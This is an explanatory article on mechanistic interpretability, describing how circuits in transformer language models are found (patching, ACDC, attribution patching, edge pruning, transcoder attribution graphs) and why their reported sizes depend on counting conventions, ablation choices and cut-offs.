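# The size of neural network circuits and how much of them people can understand

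## Circuits and how they are found

A circuit is the part of a neural network that carries out one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers draw it as a graph, with points for its components and arrows for the influence of one component on another. Circuit research is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings and not only from its inputs and outputs. The field exists because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The survey traces the current research programme to 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues described neural networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. That work dealt with image recognition, but most circuit research now concerns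 language models, almost all of which are transformers.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The model then converts the last token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which consist of many simple units called neurons and work on one position at a time.

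Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this machinery that later work builds on. No component hands its result straight to the next one. Each reads the running vector at its position, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. They call this running total the residual stream, and it does no processing of its own: at any depth it is just the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of the $i$-th layer as

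$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big)$$

where $y_0$ is the embedded input and $f_i$ the layer's own computation. Since the input is a sum, one can take it apart again and ask what each earlier component put into it. Every term becomes an arrow, and the transformer becomes a directed graph in which a component receives an arrow from every component in the layers before it, however far back.

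In this graph, a node is a unit of computation, and an edge is the influence of one node's output on another's input. Researchers choose what counts as a node, and this choice is called the granularity. They usually treat each attention head and MLP block as a node, but they can also use single neurons, or give every token position its own copy of each node. At the usual granularity, GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads, already has about 32,000 edges. A circuit is a subgraph that reproduces the model's behaviour on a given task when the rest of the graph is switched off.

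Much of this literature uses the example prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent reader continues with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes it as convenient because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and because the names, places and objects can vary within a fixed template. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) scored it by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

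### Switching parts off

The basic way to find out which nodes and edges matter is ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with a neutral or corrupted value and seeing how the output changes. Zero is the crudest neutral value, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, perhaps because later components rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant. They preferred to replace a component's activity with its average activity over sentences with three unrelated names, where no name is the obvious answer.

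Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from a second run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers pair the clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs in a single respect. In the running example, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changes the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. Researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output. They then run it on the clean prompt, but replace one head's output with the stored one and let the later layers compute as usual. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" collapses, the model needed what that head normally supplies. To test an edge instead of a whole node, they insert the stored output only at the input of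 one later component, while all other components that read from the head receive its clean output.

The direction of the swap affects which components an experiment finds. Putting corrupted values into a clean run (noising) shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) shows which are sufficient to restore it. Suppose a component C responds only if both A and B do. Noising either A or B stops C from responding, so noising finds both, whereas denoising A alone changes nothing because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough for C, denoising finds both, but noising only one of them changes nothing. Something like this second case occurs in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that start to copy the right name only when the heads that normally do so are disabled. Noising therefore makes the normal heads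 look less important than they are.

The choice of corrupted prompt also limits which components patching can find. If the two prompts differ only in which names they contain, a head that detects a repeated name behaves the same way in both, so patching it has no effect.

Used on everything at once, patching tests a finished circuit. Run the model on the clean prompts and give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is faithful. Hanna and colleagues put this on a scale. With $b$ for the full model's score on clean prompts, $b'$ for its score on corrupted ones and $m$ for the circuit's score, faithfulness is

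$$\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

If the full model had a logit difference of 3.5 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, a circuit that reached 2.8 would have a faithfulness score of 0.8. High faithfulness justifies studying the circuit in place of the model, but only for the prompts tested. It does not show that the circuit is the smallest faithful one. Some definitions require the smallest faithful subgraph, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that in practice researchers mostly test only whether a set of components is sufficient.

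### Choosing the edges

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. They started at the output and, at each step, looked for heads that directly affected the part they had already found. The resulting circuit resembles an algorithm that a person might write. Duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

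Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the backward search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher supplies a graph, clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold. ACDC starts with the whole graph, visits the nodes from output to input, and corrupts each node's incoming edges one at a time. After each corruption, it uses KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities are from the original model's. If corrupting an edge raises the divergence by less than the threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. The result can depend on the order in which ACDC visits the nodes. Because each test requires a new run of the model, the computation required grows with the number of edges. Bhaskar and colleagues consider ACDC unworkable beyond a few hundred examples or for models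 with billions of parameters.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, do without the separate tests. Their edge attribution patching (EAP) relies on the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes as one nudges a value. Multiply that rate by the gap between the corrupted and the clean value, and the product estimates what patching would have done. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ the estimate is

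$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss at the receiver's input. Two forward runs and one backward run yield this number for all edges together, and the researcher keeps the top $k$. The estimates are rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). Surprisingly, EAP still recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC on two of the three tasks they tried.

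Part of the error arises because a gradient describes only how the loss changes close to the clean value. When the loss is flat there, an edge scores near zero even if full corruption would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) on the line from the corrupted input to the clean one. Their variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), matched or beat EAP's faithfulness on the six tasks they tested. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG has the best average result on MIB, a benchmark for such methods.

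EAP scores each edge as if all the others were in place, while Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, adjusts all the edges together. It keeps the model's weights fixed and gives every edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that blends the clean value (at 1) with the corrupted value (at 0). Gradient descent tunes the masks to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, each mask is set to 0 or 1. The method uses extra memory because each node needs its own blend of all earlier outputs, but it did run on CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 3.88 million edges.

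None of these procedures is guaranteed to find a single, definitive circuit for a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia models with one copying task, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The 75 resulting circuits had different edges in different frequency bands. Yet edges found with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and in every model but the smallest, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits, so a given edge in a published circuit may be there only because of chance variation in the search.

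### From heads and neurons to features

Heads and MLP blocks are coarse nodes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) object that each one plays many unrelated roles across different texts, and they look for finer nodes. Neurons are finer, but many are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts.

The usual explanation is superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more at nearly right angles, and a network can assign a concept to each of these. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the concepts interfere a little with one another, but the benefit of representing more of them can outweigh the interference if few occur at once. Each concept then involves many neurons, and each neuron is involved in many concepts. Much of the evidence comes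 from small artificial networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studies such networks, presents superposition itself as likely to carry over to real models, and its detailed geometry as much less certain to do so.

If concepts are directions, researchers can try to learn those directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rebuilds a model's activations at one place by combining a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many entries. Researchers call the entries features. A feature is active on few inputs and often matches something a person can recognise, such as the text being in the middle of an acronym.

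A sparse autoencoder lays out what a set of activations contains, but not how the MLP block computed it. A transcoder does the latter. It takes the block's input $\mathbf{x}$ and learns to produce the block's output, again through a few active features. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the training loss as

$$\|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

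with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for the transcoder's output, $\mathbf{z}$ for the feature activations and $\lambda$ for the price of activity. Each feature has two vectors, in the terms of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024): an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the output. Edges between features follow from these, since an earlier feature influences a later one to the extent that its decoder vector lines up with the later one's encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, and they find that this makes the circuits much simpler.

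Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with such a transcoder. The resulting model picked the same next token as the original for only about half of a set of test prompts. So for each prompt they study, they add the reconstruction errors back in as extra nodes and hold the attention patterns (which token each head draws on, and how strongly) at their values from the original run. The substitute model then reproduces the original's output exactly, and the direct influences between features become linear. An attribution graph shows these influences. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the candidate outputs. The edge from $s$ to $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the activation of $s$ times the strength of its connection to $t$, and a feature's incoming edges add up to its input. The graph is a per-prompt circuit, whereas ACDC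 and EAP usually yield a task circuit, which covers a whole dataset. Its edges are calculated contributions, not measured effects, so Ameisen and colleagues check them by perturbing features in the original model. The results are generally consistent with the graph, with some deviations.

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they can miss an important part of a circuit. In the running example, according to Wang and colleagues, the crucial step in GPT-2 small is shifting the name movers' attention from "John" to "Mary". An attribution graph for that sentence could trace how the token "Mary" influences the answer, but it would not show why the heads attended to that token.

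It is less clear than it seemed in 2025 whether learned features are worth training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many features match a single neuron, both in what activates them and in what they output. Such features account for around half of all feature activity in the later layers. They are also the ones that reliably reappear when the transcoder is retrained from another random start. Keeping only the model's most active neurons, with a small trained correction, preserved its predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Transcoders were still better at representing narrow concepts. For specific two-word phrases, the best feature was active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. Neurons are therefore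 a more reasonable choice of node than the superposition hypothesis suggests, at least in later layers and at their strongest activations.

### What the methods leave to a person

The result is a subgraph whose nodes are heads, neurons or features. Conmy and colleagues treat interpreting these nodes as a separate step that follows their program and that they did not automate. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls the lack of such interpretations the major downside of the automated methods.

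Working out what the parts of a circuit do takes considerable work. To justify calling three heads "name movers", Wang and colleagues first measured where the heads attended, and found that on average 59% of their attention fell on the right name. They also confirmed that when a head attended more to a name, it pushed the output more strongly towards that name. Then they passed names through the heads' weights to test whether the heads would copy any name. The name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The circuit's other groups of heads needed separate experiments.

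Features are easier to start interpreting, because the texts that activate a feature suggest a label for it, but there are many more of them. Even after pruning, which removes nodes and edges that contribute little, Ameisen and colleagues often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which they consider too much to interpret at once. The scores that rank discovery methods offer little guidance on how well people can understand a circuit. Syed and colleagues measure agreement with circuits that people found earlier, but they concede that this does not precisely capture human understanding, because those circuits are imperfect and none exists for a task that nobody has yet understood.

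## What the size of a circuit measures

Researchers usually report a circuit's size as its number of edges or as its edge fraction, the share of all edges in the model's graph that belong to the circuit. Neither figure means much by itself, because both depend on what the researcher counts as a node, which prompts define the task, the ablation method, and how much loss of faithfulness the researcher accepts before the search stops. Changing any one of these can alter the count severalfold, even though the model and its behaviour stay the same.

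### Counting the edges of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Bhaskar and colleagues follow a convention that gives each head three separate inputs. The query and key inputs determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value input determines what it copies from them. An earlier component can affect one of these inputs without affecting the others, so each input gets its own edge from that component.

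Number the layers from 0 to 11. When the heads of layer $l$ read the residual stream, it holds the token embedding plus the outputs of 13 components from each earlier layer, which makes $1+13l$ senders. Twelve heads with three inputs each read all of them, so the number of edges into heads is

$$\sum_{l=0}^{11} 36\,(1+13l) = 36\,(12+13\cdot 66) = 31{,}320$$

The MLP block of the same layer runs after the heads and reads their 12 outputs as well, but it has only one input. That adds

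$$\sum_{l=0}^{11} (13+13l) = 13\cdot 78 = 1{,}014$$

The final output reads the embedding and all 156 components, which adds another 157. The total is 32,491.

Edges into heads make up 96% of the graph, so a rough estimate can ignore the rest. A model with $N$ heads in total has $3N$ head inputs, and each of these receives edges from about half of the heads on average:

$$3N\cdot\frac{N}{2} = \frac{3}{2}\,(\text{layers}\times\text{heads per layer})^2$$

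For GPT-2 small this gives 31,104, about 4% too low. For CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers with 40 heads each, it gives 3.84 million, while Bhaskar and colleagues report 3,872,820. Their figure matches a count that leaves out the 4,841 edges from the embedding.

Edge fractions are a poor way to compare models because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. If one model has twice as many heads as another, it has about four times as many edges, so the edge fraction of a circuit of unchanged size falls to about a quarter. A circuit of 1,000 edges is 3.1% of GPT-2 small but 0.026% of CodeLlama-13B, though it isn't a hundred times easier to read in the larger model. Even if a circuit grows in proportion to the model, a small edge fraction doesn't show that it is simple. A circuit containing a tenth of a model's heads and every edge between them has only about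 a hundredth of the model's edges.

A model with more parameters can have a smaller graph, because the number of edges depends on how many heads the model has and not on how wide they are. Bayat Makou and colleagues count 80,581 edges in Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, and 10,009 in Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers of 8. Pythia-1b's circuits therefore make up a larger fraction of its graph's edges, even though they contain fewer edges than Pythia-410m's.

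Conventions for counting edges matter just as much. Pythia-160m has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, but Bayat Makou and colleagues give it 11,467 edges, about a third as many. That figure fits a graph in which each head has a single input instead of separate query, key and value inputs. Merging those inputs accounts for 20,880 of the 21,024 missing edges. The other 144 are missing because Pythia's MLP blocks run in parallel with the heads in their own layer and can't read their outputs. If each head in a circuit depended on only one of its three inputs, two papers could report edge fractions for that circuit that differ by a factor of nearly three.

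### Finer and coarser nodes

A count of heads and MLP blocks leaves out what happens inside them. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.3 million edges between the first and second layers of an MLP block in GPT-2, which is the number of weights between them (768 × 3,072). The graph of 32,491 edges treats the whole block as one node, so the block adds one to the node count whether a task depends on all 3,072 of its neurons or on ten.

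Haider and colleagues argue that coarse nodes may overstate the size of a circuit by orders of magnitude. Their method trains masks on layers, heads, MLP blocks and single neurons at once, with a separate penalty for each level, and removing a block also removes its neurons. They found that the tasks they tested did not depend on many of the neurons inside components that coarser methods had marked as important. Size here means how much of the model takes part. Coarse nodes can also understate how many parts a person has to explain, because opening up one important block may replace a single node with hundreds of neurons.

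Using features as nodes increases the count again, because the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes. In Ameisen and colleagues' work, on the order of a hundred features are active at each position, and unpruned attribution graphs can reach millions of edges even for short prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, keep or remove each edge for all positions together. An attribution graph and a head-level circuit can therefore both have 50 nodes without being alike in any other way.

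### Prompts and replacement values

Patching misses components that behave the same way on both prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt also affects the size of the circuit. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) corrupts "John gave a drink to" by changing it to "Mary gave a drink to", which flips the answer from "Mary" to "John". Both versions call for a name, so a search can discard the components that lead the model to expect one. The resulting circuit accounts for the choice between the two names but leaves out most of what the model needs to continue the sentence. More similar prompts let a search discard more of the model, which makes the circuit look smaller.

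The choice of clean prompts affects circuit size less, at least when the task stays fixed. In the copying experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues, circuits for rare tokens were a little larger than circuits for common tokens at the same threshold. In Pythia-1.4b, the rare-token circuit contained 3.2% of the edges (roughly 2,600) and the common-token circuit 2.5% (roughly 2,000).

The type of ablation matters far more. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits by replacing the values of removed edges with values from a corrupted prompt. When they tested the circuits the same way, every circuit in the four larger models recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. When they used zeros instead, accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance. With average values, it was between 14% and 68%, depending on the model. A researcher who wanted to retain 80% of the accuracy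 under zero ablation would presumably have to keep many more edges, and so would report a larger circuit for the same task and model.

### Where the search stops

Faithfulness generally declines as a discovery method removes edges, so the method yields a curve of faithfulness against size. Researchers choose one point on that curve when they report a circuit's size.

With ACDC, researchers choose the threshold below which it removes an edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds, each about 2.5 times the next, and discarded any for which another threshold gave both a smaller circuit and a closer match to the model. This left several thresholds for each model, from which they selected one. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three.

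Different thresholds can make a comparison of circuit sizes misleading even when the models' graphs are identical. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b both have 80,581 edges. In the runs used to set the thresholds, ACDC kept 4.3% of them in the smaller model and 2.6% in the larger one. But the threshold for the larger model was 2.5 times as high, and its circuit's predictions differed more from the full model's, with a KL divergence of 0.50 against 0.29. The higher threshold alone could account for the difference in size.

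Tigges and colleagues instead fix the faithfulness and measure the size needed to reach it. They score every edge with EAP-IG, rank the edges by absolute score, and look for the shortest top portion of the ranking that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance. To avoid testing every length, they use binary search, starting with a range from 1 edge to 5% of the graph. In a graph the size of GPT-2 small's, 5% is about 1,620 edges, so the procedure would first test the top 810 or so. If these kept at least 80% of the performance, it would try about 405 next, and otherwise about 1,215, halving the range each time. About 11 tests would narrow the range to a single size.

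Adding edges can sometimes make a circuit worse, but binary search assumes that it never does. Tigges and colleagues mention, for example, copy suppression heads, which lower the score of the correct name in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. Because the ranking uses absolute scores, edges from such heads can rank near the top and reduce performance. The search may then miss a shorter portion of the ranking that would have passed.

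The meaning of the 80% cut-off also depends on the metric. For the two-name task, Tigges and colleagues use the logit difference. A circuit that barely passes has lost a fifth of the model's average logit difference, though it may still prefer "Mary" on nearly every prompt. A smaller circuit might therefore pass if the cut-off were based on the share of correct answers. KL divergence compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so it also measures changes that don't affect the answer.

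### Pruning by influence

Ameisen and colleagues shrink attribution graphs without running the model again. They use the graph to estimate how much each node contributes to the output through all paths, then remove the nodes that contribute least.

They begin by taking the absolute value of every edge weight and dividing the edges into each node by their sum. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry for target $t$ and source $s$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of the path. The matrix $A^2$ adds up the strengths of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

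$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forward, so no path can go on for ever. A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of $B$. If the graph contains several candidate output tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighted by the probability of each token.

A small graph shows how this works. Suppose the output takes 0.7 of its input from feature $f_1$, 0.2 from feature $f_2$ and 0.1 directly from the token embedding. All of $f_1$'s input comes from the embedding. For $f_2$, 0.6 comes from the embedding and 0.4 from an error node. The features reach the output only directly, so their influence is 0.7 and 0.2. The embedding has three paths:

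$$0.1 + 0.7\cdot 1 + 0.2\cdot 0.6 = 0.92$$

The error node has one path, with a strength of $0.2\cdot 0.4 = 0.08$. These last two numbers add up to 1, because every path, followed backwards, ends at a node without inputs.

To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep them from the top down, as long as their combined influence stays within a set share of the total. The total here is 1.90. With a cut-off of 90%, the embedding and $f_1$ stay, since together they have 1.62, or 85%. Adding $f_2$ would bring the share to 96%, so $f_2$ and the error node are removed. Ameisen and colleagues then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and prune the edges in the same way. Their default cut-offs, 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, typically leave a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

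A graph that keeps 80% of the influence does not necessarily keep 80% of the model's behaviour. The total in the example exceeds 1 because a path counts once for every node on it, and Ameisen and colleagues offer the percentage only as a very rough guide to what pruning loses. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, two strong inputs of opposite sign both rank high even if they cancel out. Influence does still correlate with measured effects. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the original model on 20 prompts, and the size of the resulting change in later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted.

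Two scores describe how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens without running into an error node. In the example it is the embedding's influence, 0.92. The completeness score gives partial credit. It looks at each node's immediate inputs, asks what share does not come from error nodes, and averages the answers with the nodes' influence as weights. The output and $f_1$ have no error in their inputs and $f_2$ has 40%, so completeness is

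$$\frac{1\cdot 1 + 0.7\cdot 1 + 0.2\cdot 0.6}{1+0.7+0.2} \approx 0.96$$

Pruned nodes count as errors, so pruning $f_2$ leaves a fifth of the output's input unexplained and lowers the replacement score to 0.80 and the completeness score to 0.88.

The completeness and replacement scores can differ a lot because errors compound along a path. If a fifth of every node's input is error, completeness is 0.8 regardless of path length, but only 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, had a similar completeness of 0.78 but a replacement score of only 0.37, which is consistent with the longer paths that such transcoders tend to produce.

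Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt, in which the model has to abbreviate "The International Advanced Security Group", at four cut-offs:

| Node cut-off | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

All four graphs describe the same computation, but the largest has almost nine times as many nodes as the smallest. The top 27 nodes bring completeness to 0.58. The next 28 add 0.12, the 82 after those add 0.13, and the last 99 add 0.04. The gain per node shrinks, but every addition in the table still raises completeness, so the data don't show where the circuit ends. Ameisen and colleagues call their default cut-offs arbitrary and say they chose them by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to interpret. Because they set the size partly by how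 much a person can read, it would be circular to cite the 55 nodes as evidence that the computation is simple.

The diagrams in their paper are smaller still, because they show only selected parts of a pruned graph. They often omit nodes that are necessary but dull, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure whether the remaining nodes are sufficient, so we may know that a diagram has a dozen boxes but not how faithful it is to the model.

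### Why a reported size is usually an upper bound

Once the granularity, prompts, ablation and cut-off are fixed, there is a smallest circuit that passes the test, but search methods rarely give any assurance that they have found it.

ACDC is a greedy search, so it decides on one edge at a time and never goes back. Suppose a behaviour survives if the circuit contains either edge X or both of the edges Y and Z. If ACDC tests X first, Y and Z are still in place, the output hardly changes, and ACDC removes X. It then has to keep both Y and Z, although X alone would have been enough. Checking each remaining edge at the end would not reveal the problem, because removing either Y or Z now breaks the behaviour. Methods that rank edges by separate scores can also include unnecessary edges, such as several that do the same job, or ones that lead nowhere because the next edge on the path scored below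 the cutoff.

Comparisons of methods on the same model and task show how much this matters in practice. On a version of indirect object identification with 30 sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find a circuit in GPT-2 small that was as faithful as ACDC's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. ACDC removed 96.8% of the graph's edges and Edge Pruning removed 98.8%, which by the count above leaves roughly 1,000 and 400 edges. When the researchers held the size at 3.4% of the edges and used 200 examples, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Picking one of the two names at random would give a KL divergence of about 0.69.

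Methods can rank differently in different settings. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC did far better than EAP-IG on their copying task. In models with at least 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered at most 15% of the full model's accuracy when they had as many edges as ACDC's. Across all five models, EAP-IG's circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC's to recover half of the full model's accuracy. Someone who ran only EAP-IG would have concluded that the copying circuit was several times larger than it has to be. ACDC's circuits may also be larger than necessary, and so may Edge Pruning's, because gradient descent can settle on a solution that is not the best.

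A graph with 32,491 edges has $2^{32{,}491}$ subgraphs, a number with 9,781 digits, so trying every possible circuit is infeasible. There are theoretical reasons to doubt that any algorithm can avoid most of this work in the general case. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham formalized many versions of the search for multi-layer perceptrons and worked out how hard each one is. Many are intractable, including versions that ask for the smallest sufficient circuit. This means that no algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Several versions remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

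These results concern the worst case. Trained networks may be much easier than the networks in the proofs, and a greedy search may often find a circuit close to the minimum size, but nobody can tell how close. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites Adolfi and colleagues, pursues circuit discovery with provable guarantees. ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning offer no such guarantees. When one of them finds a circuit, we know that a circuit of that size is sufficient, but a much smaller one might be too.

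### Counting edges but testing nodes

A circuit's size is an upper bound only if the circuit is as faithful as the researcher believes. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that earlier work tested circuits on the same examples used to find them, which can overstate the faithfulness of a circuit that fits those examples by accident. Bayat Makou and colleagues identify a larger problem in how the test treats edges outside the circuit.

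Edge-level evaluation corrupts every edge outside the circuit. In source-level evaluation, a node with at least one edge in the circuit sends its clean output along all of its edges, including those outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies use this kind of node-level test.

In GPT-2 small, the difference can be very large. A head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges: one to the MLP block of its own layer, 37 to each of the 11 later layers, and one to the output. If a circuit contains just one of these edges, source-level evaluation also restores the other 408. In the extreme case, a circuit made of one edge from each of the 157 senders would have 0.5% of the model's edges and pass the test perfectly, whichever edges they were, because the test would be running the whole model.

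Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on the edges that ACDC had selected in all five of their frequency conditions. This shared core leaves out many of each circuit's edges but still touches between 48% and 91% of the circuit's nodes. Across the five Pythia models, accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% with only the core's edges intact, and from 51% to 99% with source-level evaluation. The gap was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, Pythia-1.4b. In that model, the core got only about one answer in eight right, but looked almost as good as the full model under source-level evaluation.

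The 85 points apply to a deliberately incomplete set of edges. Complete circuits in the four larger models recover at least 80% of the full model's accuracy at edge level, so their scores can be inflated much less. Testing whole nodes is fine if the researcher also reports the size in nodes, as Wang and colleagues did when they described their circuit as a set of heads. The error comes from pairing an edge count with a node-level test. A researcher who removes edges until a source-level score starts to fall can continue well after the remaining edges have stopped being sufficient by themselves, and the reported size is then too small.

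## Reported sizes of published circuits

Published circuits range from a dozen nodes to hundreds of thousands of edges. The early ones in language models consist of attention heads and MLP blocks and cover a whole task. Some researchers have since used finer nodes. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, and Ameisen and colleagues used transcoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to single neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) kept heads and MLP blocks but looked for the circuit behind one answer to one prompt. The smallest circuits come from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero.

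| Model | Task | Nodes | Edges | Edge fraction | Faithfulness | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Heads and MLP blocks* | | | | | | |
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object, found by hand | 26 heads | – | – | – | Wang and colleagues, 2022 |
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object, 30 templates (ACDC) | – | 1,100 | 3.4% | KL 0.92 | Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024 |
| GPT-2 small | Same (Edge Pruning) | – | 1,100 | 3.4% | KL 0.25 | Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024 |
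| GPT-2 small | Same (Edge Pruning) | – | 390 | 1.2% | Equal to ACDC's at 3.2% | Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than (EAP) | – | 160 | 0.5% | – | Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024 |
| CodeLlama-13B | Boolean expressions | – | 1,041 | 0.03% | 79% accuracy (full model 82%) | Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024 |
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object, whole dataset | – | 1,000 | 3.1% | About 0.65 | Wu and Barez, 2026 |
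| GPT-2 small | Indirect object, one prompt | – | 1,000 | 3.1% | Below 0.5 | Wu and Barez, 2026 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | One exam question | – | 5,000 | 1.3% | 0.6 | Wu and Barez, 2026 |
| Llama-3-8B | One prompt | – | 5,000 | 0.3% | 0.4 | Wu and Barez, 2026 |
| *Transcoder features* | | | | | | |
| 18-layer model | One acronym | 55 | – | – | Completeness 0.70 | Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 |
| 18-layer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku | One prompt, typical pruned graph | Hundreds | Tens of thousands | About 0.2% | – | Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 |
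| *Neurons* | | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Subject–verb agreement | 200 | – | – | Close to 1 | Arora and colleagues, 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same, with edges pruned | Up to 1,000 | 100,000 | 10–20% of candidates | Above 0.8 | Arora and colleagues, 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Capital of the state containing Dallas | 257 | – | – | – | Arora and colleagues, 2026 |
| Weight-sparse model | Closing a string with the right quotation mark | 12 | 9 | – | Near-perfect on the task | Gao and colleagues, 2025 |

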